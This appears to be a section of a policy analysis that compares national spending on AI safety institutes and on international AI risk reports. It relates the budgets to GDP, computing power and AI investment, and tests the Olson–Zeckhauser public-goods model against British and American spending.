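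The government and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, share the institute's research. CIFAR's share affects estimates of how many people the government itself employs, but not the core budget. Britain's £66m also pays for outside research, so the fairest comparison uses the full C$50m, which already includes CIFAR's share.

Readers could make a similar mistake with the Alignment Project, the research fund led by UK AISI. Japan's Cabinet Office describes it as a fund of about ¥3bn that the British and Canadian institutes set up together. Companies and charities also contributed, so it would be wrong to credit Canada with half. Any cash from the Canadian AI Safety Institute may already be part of the C$50m.

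In 2024, while Canada was still designing its AI safety institute, the Schwartz Reisman Institute thought the new body might combine research with regulation, as the EU's AI Office does. Parliament was then considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which took a similar approach to the EU's. The bill lapsed in January 2025, so it gave the safety institute no enforcement powers. The safety institute's budget is therefore easier to compare with UK AISI's than the AI Office's is.

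### How firm are the figures?

Canada's figure below is a multi-year pledge with a known period. Singapore's is a grant divided by an assumed number of years. Japan's two figures are official, but both come from supplementary budgets. The EU's is a start-up sum for an office that does much more than test models, so the table gives no yearly amount for the EU. None of the figures is an official yearly budget like the one Britain publishes for UK AISI, and none is a press estimate. Empty cells mark missing figures, not zeros.

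| Body and host | Yearly amount | Where the figure comes from | Staff | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: safety unit of the AI Office, in DG Connect | | €46.5m start-up budget for the whole AI Office | | |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute, in IPA (before the expansion) | ¥380m | Supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 | 31, including shared posts | Official, one-off |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute, in IPA (after the expansion) | Up to ¥8.8bn | Supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, mostly for use in fiscal 2026 | 60 planned | Official, one-off |
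| South Korea: AI Safety Institute, in ETRI | | | | |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | S$10m | S$50m grant from 2022, divided by an assumed five years | | Multi-year pledge divided by years, period unconfirmed |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute, with research through CIFAR | C$10m | C$50m for 2024 to 2029 | | Multi-year pledge divided by years |

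## Who pays for the International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel?

Two groups of scientists now report to the world's governments on the risks of AI. Britain commissioned the older project, the International AI Safety Report, and UK AISI provides most of the staff who run it. The newer one, a UN panel, borrows staff from existing UN bodies and takes donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund. The funders of this work are easier to identify than the amounts they pay.

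Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN scientific panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, helps run the International AI Safety Report, and several members of Mila's community contributed to the UN panel's first report.

### A report commissioned by Britain

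The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, when Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between.

The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research and, according to the Australian Government's page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), makes no specific policy recommendations. A review takes a lot of expert time but little computing, so even a generously funded report would probably cost far less than an institute that tests models.

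More than 100 independent experts wrote the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, according to its press release (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). The listed writers include researchers from Oxford and Maastricht universities, the think tanks Demos and the Carnegie Endowment, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

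Governments and international organisations also nominate people to a panel that advises Bengio. An early list from the UK Government included both officials and academics. France's member was its national coordinator for AI, Germany's was the head of a large AI research centre, and India's was a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.

### What Britain pays for

Britain's clearest contribution is the secretariat, which does the practical work of producing the report. The interim version, the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), credits a secretariat hosted by the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), along with one person from Mila. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* lists eight people from UK AISI and five from Mila. The 2026 edition lists nine from UK AISI.

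These nine people probably account for a very small part of UK AISI's £66m budget. If each worked on the report full time, at an illustrative cost of £100,000 a year including overheads, the total would be £900,000, or 1.4% of the budget. Some of them may also have had other duties.

The full British contribution could be several times larger, depending on who pays Bengio's team and the writers. Mila may pay its own staff, perhaps with Canadian public money, or Britain may pay Mila to provide them. Two of Bengio's advisers became consultants to the report team in July 2025. Consultants are usually paid, but it isn't clear from the title who paid them or how much.

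DSIT's single budget figure for UK AISI doesn't show how much Britain spends on the International AI Safety Report. The best evidence would be the government's contracts and grants for the report, or a minister's answer to a parliamentary question about its cost. It is fair to call Britain the report's main organiser and probably its main funder, but any total would be a guess without that evidence.

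Other governments contribute too, even if they send no cash. Australia's member of the 2026 advisory panel, Liming Zhu, is a research director at CSIRO, the national science agency. If he did this work during his normal working hours, Australian taxpayers paid for it. Nicole Wheeler, one of the writers, works for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, so a second British public body may have contributed some of her time.

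This donated time could easily be worth as much as the secretariat costs. If 100 experts each spent ten days on the report, they would contribute 1,000 days, or between four and five years of one person's work, worth £500,000 at £500 a day. But crediting the whole amount to governments would be misleading, since many of the experts work for universities or charities.

### Which governments back it?

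The 2026 edition has an advisory panel with nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", including the EU, the OECD and the UN. This shows broad interest, but a government can nominate an adviser without paying anything or agreeing with the report's conclusions.

The phrase also doesn't show whether the United States nominated anyone in 2026 or endorsed the result. The November 2025 update credits the American academics Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, and two researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing. None of them represented Washington or Beijing, so their participation is little evidence of either government's position.

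The British state owns the copyright in the 2025 update, which fits its role as the commissioning government. Anyone can read the report for free, so a country that contributed nothing gets the same text as Britain. Organising the report may give Britain other benefits, such as contacts with the experts and some influence over the report's scope and timing.

### How the UN set up its panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. It did so by consensus, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, so no country forced a vote. The terms are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025):

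- The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and none can work for the UN.
- It publishes one summary report a year and can add shorter briefs. These can inform policy but not prescribe it, and military AI is outside the panel's remit.
- Members must disclose their conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their term.
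- One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

The resolution doesn't mention pay. It also gives no estimate of the panel's cost.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN scientific panel. When Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

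The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She objected to the UN having such a panel at all, so a cheaper one would probably not have satisfied her government.

The panel nonetheless has two American members, the most any country can have, so American experts can help shape its findings without their government's support. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists the two as Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. It also lists Sonia Livingstone from Britain and Leslie Teo from Singapore.

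The votes are a poor guide to who will pay. Most of the 117 countries that voted in favour are not among the panel's named donors. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of concerns about the Russian member, who it said had links to a state-owned bank. Britain's representative spoke about trust and independence, and urged the members to publish their procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements.

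### Where the UN panel's money comes from

The General Assembly asked Guterres to provide a secretariat "within existing resources and mandates", so existing UN bodies have to staff it without new money. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO agreed to provide people.

At a press conference that February, the South African journalist Sherwin Bryce-Pease asked Guterres how a UN that expected to run out of money by July could support the panel. Guterres replied that he was sure there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" but didn't name a sum or a donor, according to the UN transcript. He also said he expected member states to pay their dues and change the UN's financial rules.

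The resolution also encourages governments, companies, foundations and others to make voluntary contributions, particularly to help people from developing countries travel to meetings. It requires the UN to make these contributions public.

By July 2026 the UN panel had named four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained that the panel's report didn't give the amounts, the conditions or the split between cash and help in kind. Without these details, readers can't compare the donors' contributions.

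Spain offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting, which took place in Madrid in April. Some of its contribution may therefore have been the venue and hospitality rather than money paid to the UN.

In June, Bengio asked the General Assembly to keep funding such meetings and said the Madrid meeting had been essential for agreeing on the structure of the first report (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). A meeting of all 40 members would cost about $200,000, assuming $5,000 each for flights and hotels. That is a very small sum for most governments, so it is a little odd that the chair of a UN panel had to ask for it.

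The members' time is probably worth more than the cost of their travel. Bengio said that most of them had two or three meetings a week, and Ressa said that they had all spent much more time than they expected. If each member worked one day a week for the 20 weeks between their appointment and the report's publication, they worked 800 days in total, worth $800,000 at $1,000 a day. If the UN doesn't pay the members, they and their employers are covering this cost.

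### Can donors influence the panel?

Tucker and colleagues argued that outsiders couldn't rule out donor influence on the panel's findings, because the panel had not published the details of its funding or its members' declarations of interests. They didn't claim that any such influence had occurred. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so her criticism didn't come from wanting it to fail.

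One proposal is for governments to pay into a common pool, so that no donor's money is tied to particular work. It also calls for a clearer separation between the scientists and the secretariat, because the UN office that houses the secretariat has its own policies to promote. Pooling would help limit donors' influence, but it might make raising money harder, because a government can get more credit for hosting a meeting in its own capital than for paying into a fund.

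Ressa told the General Assembly that the panel already had safeguards. Members update their declarations of interests, for example, and the panel limits who can attend its meetings and see its documents. These measures could work well, but the public can't check them if the declarations are private.

The dispute had grown by September. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), published in the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A conflict of interest doesn't prove bias, but it makes the missing details more important, because a donor with a stake in an AI company has an interest in how the panel describes the risks of that company's products.

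The British-run report has a different weakness, its dependence on one government. Britain wants AI companies to invest in the country, and UK AISI needs their cooperation to test models. The independent chair and the international advisers give the report some protection, but Britain could still decide not to commission another edition.

### The UN panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva the following week. The report's main warning was that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The next report is due in time for a second meeting in New York in May 2027.

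The panel's preliminary report covers seven areas, including health, education, the economy, human rights and child safety. In June, India's representative had urged the panel to give the benefits of AI as much attention as its risks. Tucker and colleagues thought it had emphasized the most advanced models and catastrophic risks too much, and the harms of existing systems too little. Because the panel's work extends beyond risk, only part of its cost goes to assessing AI risk. The International AI Safety Report focuses more narrowly on risks and ways to reduce them, so comparing the two budgets directly would be misleading even if both were public.

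### Who would pay under the UN scale?

Instead of relying on donations for its regular budget, the UN has the General Assembly assign each member a fixed percentage of the total. This percentage is based mostly on gross national income, which is close to GDP but includes income from abroad. For 2025 to 2027, the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) averages income over three- and six-year periods, then adjusts for debt and low income per person. Each country pays between 0.001% and 22% of the budget.

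The table shows what some UN members would owe if an international report on AI risk cost $10m a year and all members shared the whole cost on this scale. The $10m is illustrative, not an estimate of either report's cost.

| Country | Share of the UN regular budget | Share of $10m |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | $2,200,000 |
| China | 20.004% | $2,000,400 |
| Japan | 6.930% | $693,000 |
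| Germany | 5.692% | $569,200 |
| Britain | 3.991% | $399,100 |
| Canada | 2.543% | $254,300 |
| South Korea | 2.349% | $234,900 |
| Singapore | 0.479% | $47,900 |

The United States would pay about 5.5 times as much as Britain and 46 times as much as Singapore. Its share is at the 22% cap, which suggests it would be higher without one. The EU's 27 members would together pay $2.22m, slightly more than the United States. The poorest countries would pay between $100 and $1,000 each.

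Britain's $399,100 is about £300,000 at the earlier exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, or less than 0.5% of UK AISI's yearly budget. Paying for the whole $10m report would cost Britain about £7.5m, or 25 times as much.

Germany, Japan and Spain would together owe about $1.45m of the $10m. Because their donations are voluntary, they might be paying more or less than this share of the UN panel's costs. We can safely conclude only that they have chosen to pay something extra, while the other 190 UN members are not among the named government donors.

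### Will countries pay what they owe?

A fixed scale doesn't guarantee that states will pay. The United States paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget in 2025, and its unpaid dues rose to nearly $2.2bn, according to the Better World Campaign, an American group that supports the UN. The UN Committee on Contributions' *Contributions received for 2025 for the United Nations Regular Budget* (2025) shows that Britain paid its $136.8m on 10 January that year and Singapore paid its $16.4m three days later.

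By the end of September 2025, the UN had collected 66.2% of that year's dues, according to IISD, a research organisation that follows UN negotiations. If members paid for the notional $10m report at the same rate, they would have paid about $6.6m by then. If every member except the United States paid in full, the total would be $7.8m.

The UN's penalty for late payment takes effect slowly. A country loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two full years. The United States could still vote against the AI panel in February 2026 after paying nothing to the regular budget for a year.

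The UN scale would fix Britain's share at 4% but might not raise much from the United States. It could still improve on voluntary funding, because almost all of the 78% owed by other countries would come from ones that haven't objected to the panel. By mid-November, 143 countries had paid their 2025 UN dues in full, and many of them would probably never volunteer money for an AI report.

Voluntary funding has the advantage of speed. Bengio's team published its interim report six months after the Bletchley summit. UN members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel, and its preliminary report came out 21 months later. A delay of more than a year is a serious drawback when the technology changes this fast. But UN members spent much of that time negotiating the panel's terms and choosing who would sit on it, so guaranteed funding alone would not have made the UN as quick as Britain.

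The UN panel currently gets only some of the benefits of a fixed scale. When regular UN staff work for the panel, the countries that fund the UN's regular budget indirectly cover part of the panel's cost. (The International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO have their own budgets.) But the panel relies on donors for activities such as meetings. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms in the session that begins in September 2027, and could then give it a dedicated budget funded by members according to the scale.

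## How does spending compare with GDP, computing power and AI firms?

As a share of GDP, Britain spends about 66 times as much on its AI safety body as the United States does. Singapore's share is more than half of Britain's, and so is Japan's since it expanded its institute. The United States has the lowest share of the five countries with usable budget figures.

### One currency and four measures of size

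The dollar figures below use rounded exchange rates of US$1.33 to the pound, ¥150 to the US dollar, US$0.72 to the Canadian dollar and US$0.77 to the Singapore dollar.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output for 2026 at $126.3tn at market exchange rates. The American share is $32.4tn, according to the IMF estimates in Wikipedia's *List of countries by GDP (nominal)*. The other GDP figures in the table are rounded estimates. They are good enough to rank the countries, although Britain and Japan are close together. (The UN's scale of assessments puts Japan well ahead.)

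The computing shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which adds up the performance of 500 systems by location. Its dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, but the paper describes the split between countries as broadly representative. The research organisation Epoch AI gives the same shares for the United States and China in May 2025.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) supplies the last two columns. Notable models are those that Epoch AI's researchers judged important, for example because they advanced the state of the art. Private investment covers venture capital and similar funding for AI companies.

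| | Core budget, $m a year | GDP, $tn | Share of AI supercomputing, March 2025 | Notable models, 2025 | Private AI investment, 2025, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 32.4 | 75% | 50 | 285.9 |
| European Union | | 22 | 5% | 1 | 10.4 to 15.0 |
| Japan, before expansion | 2.5 | 4.4 | Under 5% | Not listed | 1.1 |
| Japan, after expansion | Up to 47 | 4.4 | Under 5% | Not listed | 1.1 |
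| Britain | 88 | 4.3 | Under 5% | 1 | 5.9 |
| Canada | 7.2 | 2.4 | Under 5% | 1 | 4.3 |
| South Korea | | 1.9 | Under 5% | 5 | 1.8 |
| Singapore | 7.7 | 0.6 | Under 5% | Not listed | 1.8 |

Japan's larger figure is the yearly average of about ¥7bn. The range for European investment is also calculated, and runs from the combined $10.4bn received by the four EU countries on Stanford HAI's list to the $15.0bn received by all of Europe except Britain, which includes countries outside the EU.

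AI capacity is much more concentrated than GDP. The United States has about 26% of world output, but 75% of known supercomputing power and 83% of private AI investment. Britain has about 3% of world output and 2% of the investment. American spending on AI safety therefore looks even lower relative to the country's AI industry than to its economy.

The next table divides each budget by each measure of size. "At least" marks a lower bound. Countries outside the United States, China and the EU share about 5.4% of known supercomputing, so the calculation assumes that each smaller country has all of that 5.4%.

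| | Per $1m of GDP | Per percentage point of AI supercomputing | Per notable model | Per $1,000 of private AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | $20.4 | At least $16m | $88m | $14.9 |
| Singapore | $12.8 | At least $1.4m | | $4.2 |
| Japan, after expansion | $10.7 | At least $8.7m | | $42.3 |
| Canada | $3.0 | At least $1.3m | $7.2m | $1.7 |
| United States, all of NIST's AI work | $1.7 | $0.7m | $1.1m | $0.19 |
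| Japan, before expansion | $0.6 | At least $0.5m | | $2.3 |
| United States, CAISI only | $0.3 | $0.1m | $0.2m | $0.03 |

Counting only CAISI's $10m, the United States ranks last on every measure. If all of NIST's AI work is included, the United States spends more relative to GDP than Japan did on its old institute, but still less than Canada.

### Britain and the United States, step by step

UK AISI's budget of £66m ($87.8m) is $20.4 for every million dollars of British GDP ($4.3tn). CAISI's $10m is 31 cents for every million dollars of US GDP ($32.4tn). Relative to GDP, UK AISI's budget is therefore 66 times CAISI's, because it is 8.8 times as large in dollars and the US economy is about 7.5 times the size of Britain's.

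An error in the figure for British GDP would not change Britain's ratio much. Springboard India's *World Economic Outlook, 2026* reports that the IMF put India's GDP at $4.15tn, behind Britain's. If Britain's GDP were only just above that, its ratio would be $21.2 instead of $20.4.

The choice of budgets matters much more. Each number in the next table is Britain's budget-to-GDP ratio divided by America's. The rows show the current British budget and the two ways of spreading the extra £120m announced in October 2026. The middle column adds half of NIST's spending on other AI work to CAISI's budget.

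| UK AISI's yearly budget | CAISI only, $10m | With half of NIST's other AI work, $33m | With all of it, $55m |
|---|---|---|---|
| £66m (2025/26) | 66 | 20 | 12 |
| £90m (increase spread over four years) | 90 | 28 | 16 |
| £120m (increase spread over two years) | 120 | 37 | 22 |

Relative to GDP, Britain could be spending anywhere from 12 to 120 times as much as the United States. The United States would have to spend about $660m a year to match Britain's current ratio. Even the $100m a year in the draft Great American AI Act would come to only $3.1 per million dollars of GDP, about the same as Canada.

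This also makes hidden American spending a less convincing explanation for the gap. Other agencies could easily be spending the extra $78m a year needed to match Britain in dollars, but matching Britain relative to GDP would take an extra $650m, a large programme even for the Pentagon.

The gap is wider relative to AI capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* leaves 5.4% of supercomputing for smaller countries. Even if Britain had all of it, the United States would have about 14 times as much computing. Britain would then be spending about 120 times as much per unit of computing as CAISI, or 22 times as much with the $55m figure. The true gap is probably much larger, since Britain shares that 5.4% with Japan, India, the Gulf states and many others. Europe 2031's more recent *Compute Forecast* also suggests a larger gap, since it assumes that all of Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI computing,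 most of it in the Nordic countries.

Relative to private AI investment, Britain spends about 425 times as much as the United States using CAISI's $10m, and 77 times as much using the $55m. But a few very large deals make up most of that investment, and OpenAI alone raised $40bn in one round in 2025. Counting companies instead of dollars reduces the effect of these deals. Stanford HAI counted 1,953 newly funded AI companies in the United States that year and 172 in Britain. Britain spent about $510,000 on its safety body for each of these companies, and the United States about $5,100, using the $10m figure. That is a gap of about 100 times, closer to the one based on GDP.

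In September 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* argued that US spending on AI safety did not match its spending on advancing AI. It called the safety budget "middling at best" even when converted to a yearly figure. The group was campaigning for more money, but it was right to be cautious about yearly figures. In dollars per year, the US budget was ordinary then and still is. It is slightly above Canada's and Singapore's, and looks small only relative to the size of the country.

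### Singapore and Japan

Singapore spends $12.8 per million dollars of GDP, about 63% of the British ratio, so Britain isn't the only smaller country that spends heavily on AI safety for its size.

The Singapore figure is less certain than the British one because it assumes that the S$50m grant lasts five years. The ratio would be about $16 if the grant lasted four years and about $6 if it lasted ten. The grant may also cover unrelated research, but even if only a quarter of the S$10m a year went to AI safety, Singapore would spend about ten times as much as the United States relative to GDP.

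Part of the explanation may be that a safety body has a minimum useful size. It needs enough engineers to run tests, people who understand biology and hacking, and someone to deal with the companies. These costs don't shrink much in a small country. Singapore, Canada and the United States all have budgets between $7m and $10m, although the American economy is about 50 times the size of Singapore's. Most of the difference between their ratios of spending to GDP therefore comes from the size of their economies.

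Fixed costs can't explain why Britain spends about nine times as much as any of those three, or why Japan's spending rose from 58 cents per million dollars of GDP to $10.7 in about a year. Japan's rise shows that a country's place in this ranking can depend heavily on a single budget decision. If the institute had spent the whole ¥8.8bn in 12 months instead of 15, Japan's ratio would be $13.3, slightly above Singapore's.

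### Do larger countries spend a larger share?

Olson and Zeckhauser's test for NATO can also be applied to these countries. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1, when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other, to 1, when they match. The exploitation hypothesis predicts a positive correlation between a country's GDP and the share of GDP it spends, such as the 0.490 found for NATO in 1964.

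With Japan's old budget, the five countries rank as follows:

| | Rank by GDP | Rank by spending ratio | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| Japan | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Britain | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Canada | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Singapore | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 34. For n countries, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 204/120, or −0.70. With Japan's new budget, it is −0.50. Both correlations have the opposite sign from the one the exploitation hypothesis predicts.

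Neither correlation is statistically significant. With all seven cases, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level on a two-sided test. Without the EU and South Korea, only a perfect 1 or −1 would be significant. If the rankings of the remaining five were unrelated, a correlation of 0.70 or more in either direction would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The correlations also depend on Japan's economy being larger than Britain's, and would be −0.40 and −0.30 if Britain's were larger.

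The same calculation for computing power needs a figure for each country, and the available figures are poor. *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, by the data-centre operator TRG Datacenters, puts Britain's computing power at the equivalent of about 120,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An anonymous blog post, Mr Branding's *United States Anchors the Field* (2025), appears to use the same count. In the same unit, it gives 39.7 million for the United States, about 51,000 for Japan, 6,200 for Singapore and 3,100 for Canada.

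These totals include planned clusters that are not yet built. The American figure is more than twice the 17.1 million H100 equivalents that Stanford HAI estimates existed worldwide at the end of 2025. Almost all of South Korea's 5.1 million comes from one planned site. The United States is probably far ahead, and Britain is probably ahead of Japan. The order of the smaller countries is less reliable, and Canada's total looks implausibly low given that it has 337 data centres and Japan has 222.

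The next table gives the correlation between each measure of size and spending relative to that measure.

| Measure of size | Countries | With Japan's old budget | With Japan's new budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | Five | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| GDP | Without Britain | −1.00 | −0.80 |
| AI computing, including planned | Five | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| AI computing, including planned | Without Britain | −1.00 | −1.00 |
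| Private AI investment | Five | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| Private AI investment | Without Britain | −0.80 | −1.00 |

Removing Britain never weakens the negative correlation. Britain has a mid-sized economy and a very high ratio, so including it mostly weakens a pattern that the other four countries follow more closely, with smaller countries spending a larger share. But no result for four countries can be statistically significant, because they can be ranked in only 24 ways and chance would produce a perfect match or a perfect reversal one time in 12.

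The −1.00 for computing across all five countries passes the test but means little. American computing in this count is almost 13,000 times Canada's, while the largest budget is only 12 times the smallest. When budgets vary so much less than computing, dividing one by the other will almost always give the country with the most computing the lowest ratio. GDP has a milder version of this problem, because the ratios would tend to fall as GDP rose even if governments chose their budgets at random.

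Comparing size with total budgets avoids this problem. The correlation between GDP and budget is 0.10 using Japan's old budget and 0.50 using its new one. For computing power, the correlations are 0.60 and 0.70. Larger countries may therefore spend somewhat more in total, though five cases are too few to be sure. That would not be enough to support the exploitation hypothesis, which requires spending to rise faster than size.

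Filling in the missing budgets could change the result. The Center for AI Policy assumed that the EU's €46.5m would last five years. At $1.16 to the euro, that is about $11m a year, or 49 cents per million dollars of GDP, which is lower than every country here except the United States. With the EU included, the GDP correlation for six cases would be −0.83 using Japan's old budget and −0.71 using its new one, both weaker than the 0.89 needed for significance with six cases. If South Korea turned out to spend between about $6m and $24m a year, the correlation for seven cases using Japan's old budget would be −0.79, which is at the threshold. South Korea's budget alone could therefore decide whether the result is significant, which is a good reason not to give the test much weight either way.

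### Where is Google DeepMind?

Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner. Stanford HAI's count by organisation includes DeepMind's research under Google, which released 12 notable models in 2025. The count by country assigns a model to every country where any of its authors' institutions is based, so a model can count for both Britain and the United States. But Britain has only one model for 2025, so few if any of Google's seem to count as British.

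If all 12 DeepMind models also counted as British, Britain would have 13 notable models, third behind the United States and China. Its spending per model would fall from $88m to $6.8m, which is still 34 times CAISI's, or six times if CAISI's spending is taken as $55m.

Whether to count DeepMind as British AI capacity depends on the purpose of the comparison. Its London staff add to Britain's ability to build and understand advanced AI, and UK AISI can recruit from the same city. But its American owner, Google, controls its budget and receives its profits. Private investment figures leave out almost all of DeepMind's spending because they count funding rounds, and Google funds its subsidiary directly.

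Computing power is hard to assign to countries for similar reasons. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* warns that a system's location doesn't determine who owns it or who can use it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of their machines are abroad, so a data centre in Britain may belong to one of them and serve users in the United States.

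Each site counts for the country where it is located, regardless of who uses it. Epoch AI lists two large sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the water from Singapore. They count for Malaysia even if Singaporean companies use them. A planned campus in Abu Dhabi counts for the United Arab Emirates, although Epoch AI names American companies among its expected users.

More recent data confirm the American lead but don't give a share for each country. By November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 99 large AI data centres, and the five with the most computing power were all in the United States. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, around 12 times the total that TRG Datacenters gives for all of Britain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its tracking covered about 44% of the world's AI computing in September 2026, when it included 86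 sites. The country shares used here are based on coverage of only 10–20%, so new shares calculated from Epoch AI's data would be useful.

### The missing country

China, the most important omission, has the world's second-largest national economy, at around $20tn, and about 15% of known AI supercomputing capacity. It produced 30 notable AI models in 2025. Its $12.4bn of private AI investment understates the total, because state-backed funds put an estimated $184bn into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI.

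These rankings exclude China because there is no budget for a Chinese AI safety body to compare. China would have to spend about $400m a year to match Britain's ratio of spending to GDP, and about $6m to match America's. With Japan's old budget, the correlation between GDP and this ratio across six countries would be −0.77 if China had the lowest ratio and −0.26 if it had the highest. Even a Chinese programme larger than Britain's relative to GDP would therefore not produce the positive correlation that Olson and Zeckhauser found for NATO.

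## Does British spending contradict the Olson–Zeckhauser prediction?

If the British and the Americans cared equally about AI safety, and anyone in the world could use what their AI safety bodies produced, the Olson–Zeckhauser model would predict that Britain spends nothing on UK AISI. In the model, a smaller country with the same tastes spends anything only if its income nearly matches the larger one's. Because AI safety takes up such a tiny share of income, Britain's GDP would have to be more than 99.998% of America's, but it is 13%.

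Britain spends almost nine times as much as the United States, though the American economy is about 7.5 times the size of Britain's. Looking back at the NATO paper, Zeckhauser (2015) wrote that the biggest player has the most compelling reasons to contribute. If the United States cared as much as Britain does relative to its income, it would spend about $660m a year, and Britain could close UK AISI and still benefit from the results.

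*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) is the published work closest to this question. It applies the general theory of public goods to AI safety but doesn't test the size prediction on budgets. It argues that states may underinvest because they can benefit from safety work that others pay for. It also uses Olson's idea of a "privileged group", whose members have enough resources and enough at stake to provide a good whatever anyone else does. It applies this idea to the great powers, which might enforce safety standards for their own purposes and so help everyone else. By that reasoning, the United States is the natural provider, which makes Britain's position even odder.

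*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws lessons from simulated races to build advanced AI, also predicts that states and companies will contribute unequally to safety. It concludes that some must pay for the "safety commons" even if others free-ride. Britain may be one of those that pay, but that doesn't explain why it would volunteer.

### Does Britain value safety more?

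Olson and Zeckhauser expected the member that values the good most to pay the most, and that member needn't be the richest. Britain could therefore spend the most without contradicting them, if it valued AI safety enough.

The model gives a figure for "enough". For any country that contributes, the earlier rule for its best contribution rearranges to:

G = a·(w − g) / (1 − a)

G is the total that all countries supply, w is the country's income, g is its own contribution, and a is the weight it gives the public good relative to everything else. When a and g are tiny, the equation is almost exactly G = a·w. Every contributor must therefore have nearly the same a·w, and a country with a lower a·w pays nothing.

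Suppose Britain and the United States are the only contributors. Together they spend $97.8m a year. Dividing this total by each country's GDP gives Britain a weight of about 22.7 millionths and the United States a weight of about 3.0 millionths. Britain's weight is 7.5 times as large, which is also the ratio of US to British GDP. If the United States paid nothing, 7.5 would be the minimum ratio between the weights.

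A gap of that size would mean that Britain, with about a fifth of America's population, values an extra dollar of safety work as much as the whole United States does. The British might worry more because they depend on models from foreign companies that their government has little power over. But Americans have far more wealth and infrastructure to protect, and the difference in worry is unlikely to be large enough to offset that.

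Adding the other contributors makes the calculation look worse.

| Country | GDP, $tn | Implied weight, compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 32.4 | 1 |
| Japan | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| Britain | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canada | 2.4 | 13.5 |
| Singapore | 0.6 | 54 |

The table doesn't list what each country spends because the amounts barely affect the implied weights, which are calculated only from GDP and whether a country spends anything. Japan's implied weight is 7.4 times America's whether Japan's institute gets ¥380m or ¥8.8bn. Singapore's is seven times Britain's, although Singapore spends less than a tenth as much.

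The result is also fragile, because it depends on the weights being set more precisely than any government knows its own preferences. In the two-country version, lowering the American weight by 0.0003% would reduce CAISI's budget to zero, and raising it by about 0.002% would do the same to UK AISI's.

The 7.5 figure is how strong British preferences would have to be, but it can't explain British spending, because it is calculated by assuming that the model is right and that Britain pays. Higher British valuation would explain the spending if somebody measured it separately, for instance by asking people in both countries what they would pay to reduce the same risk.

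Olson and Zeckhauser noted in their 1966 paper that a member may pay more in return for influence over an alliance's policy. Once it has the policy it wants, it values the common good more and pays still more, while the members that gave up influence pay less. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit and commissioned the first international report, so international work on AI safety may suit British priorities unusually well. On this account, Britain values that work highly partly because it spent on it early.

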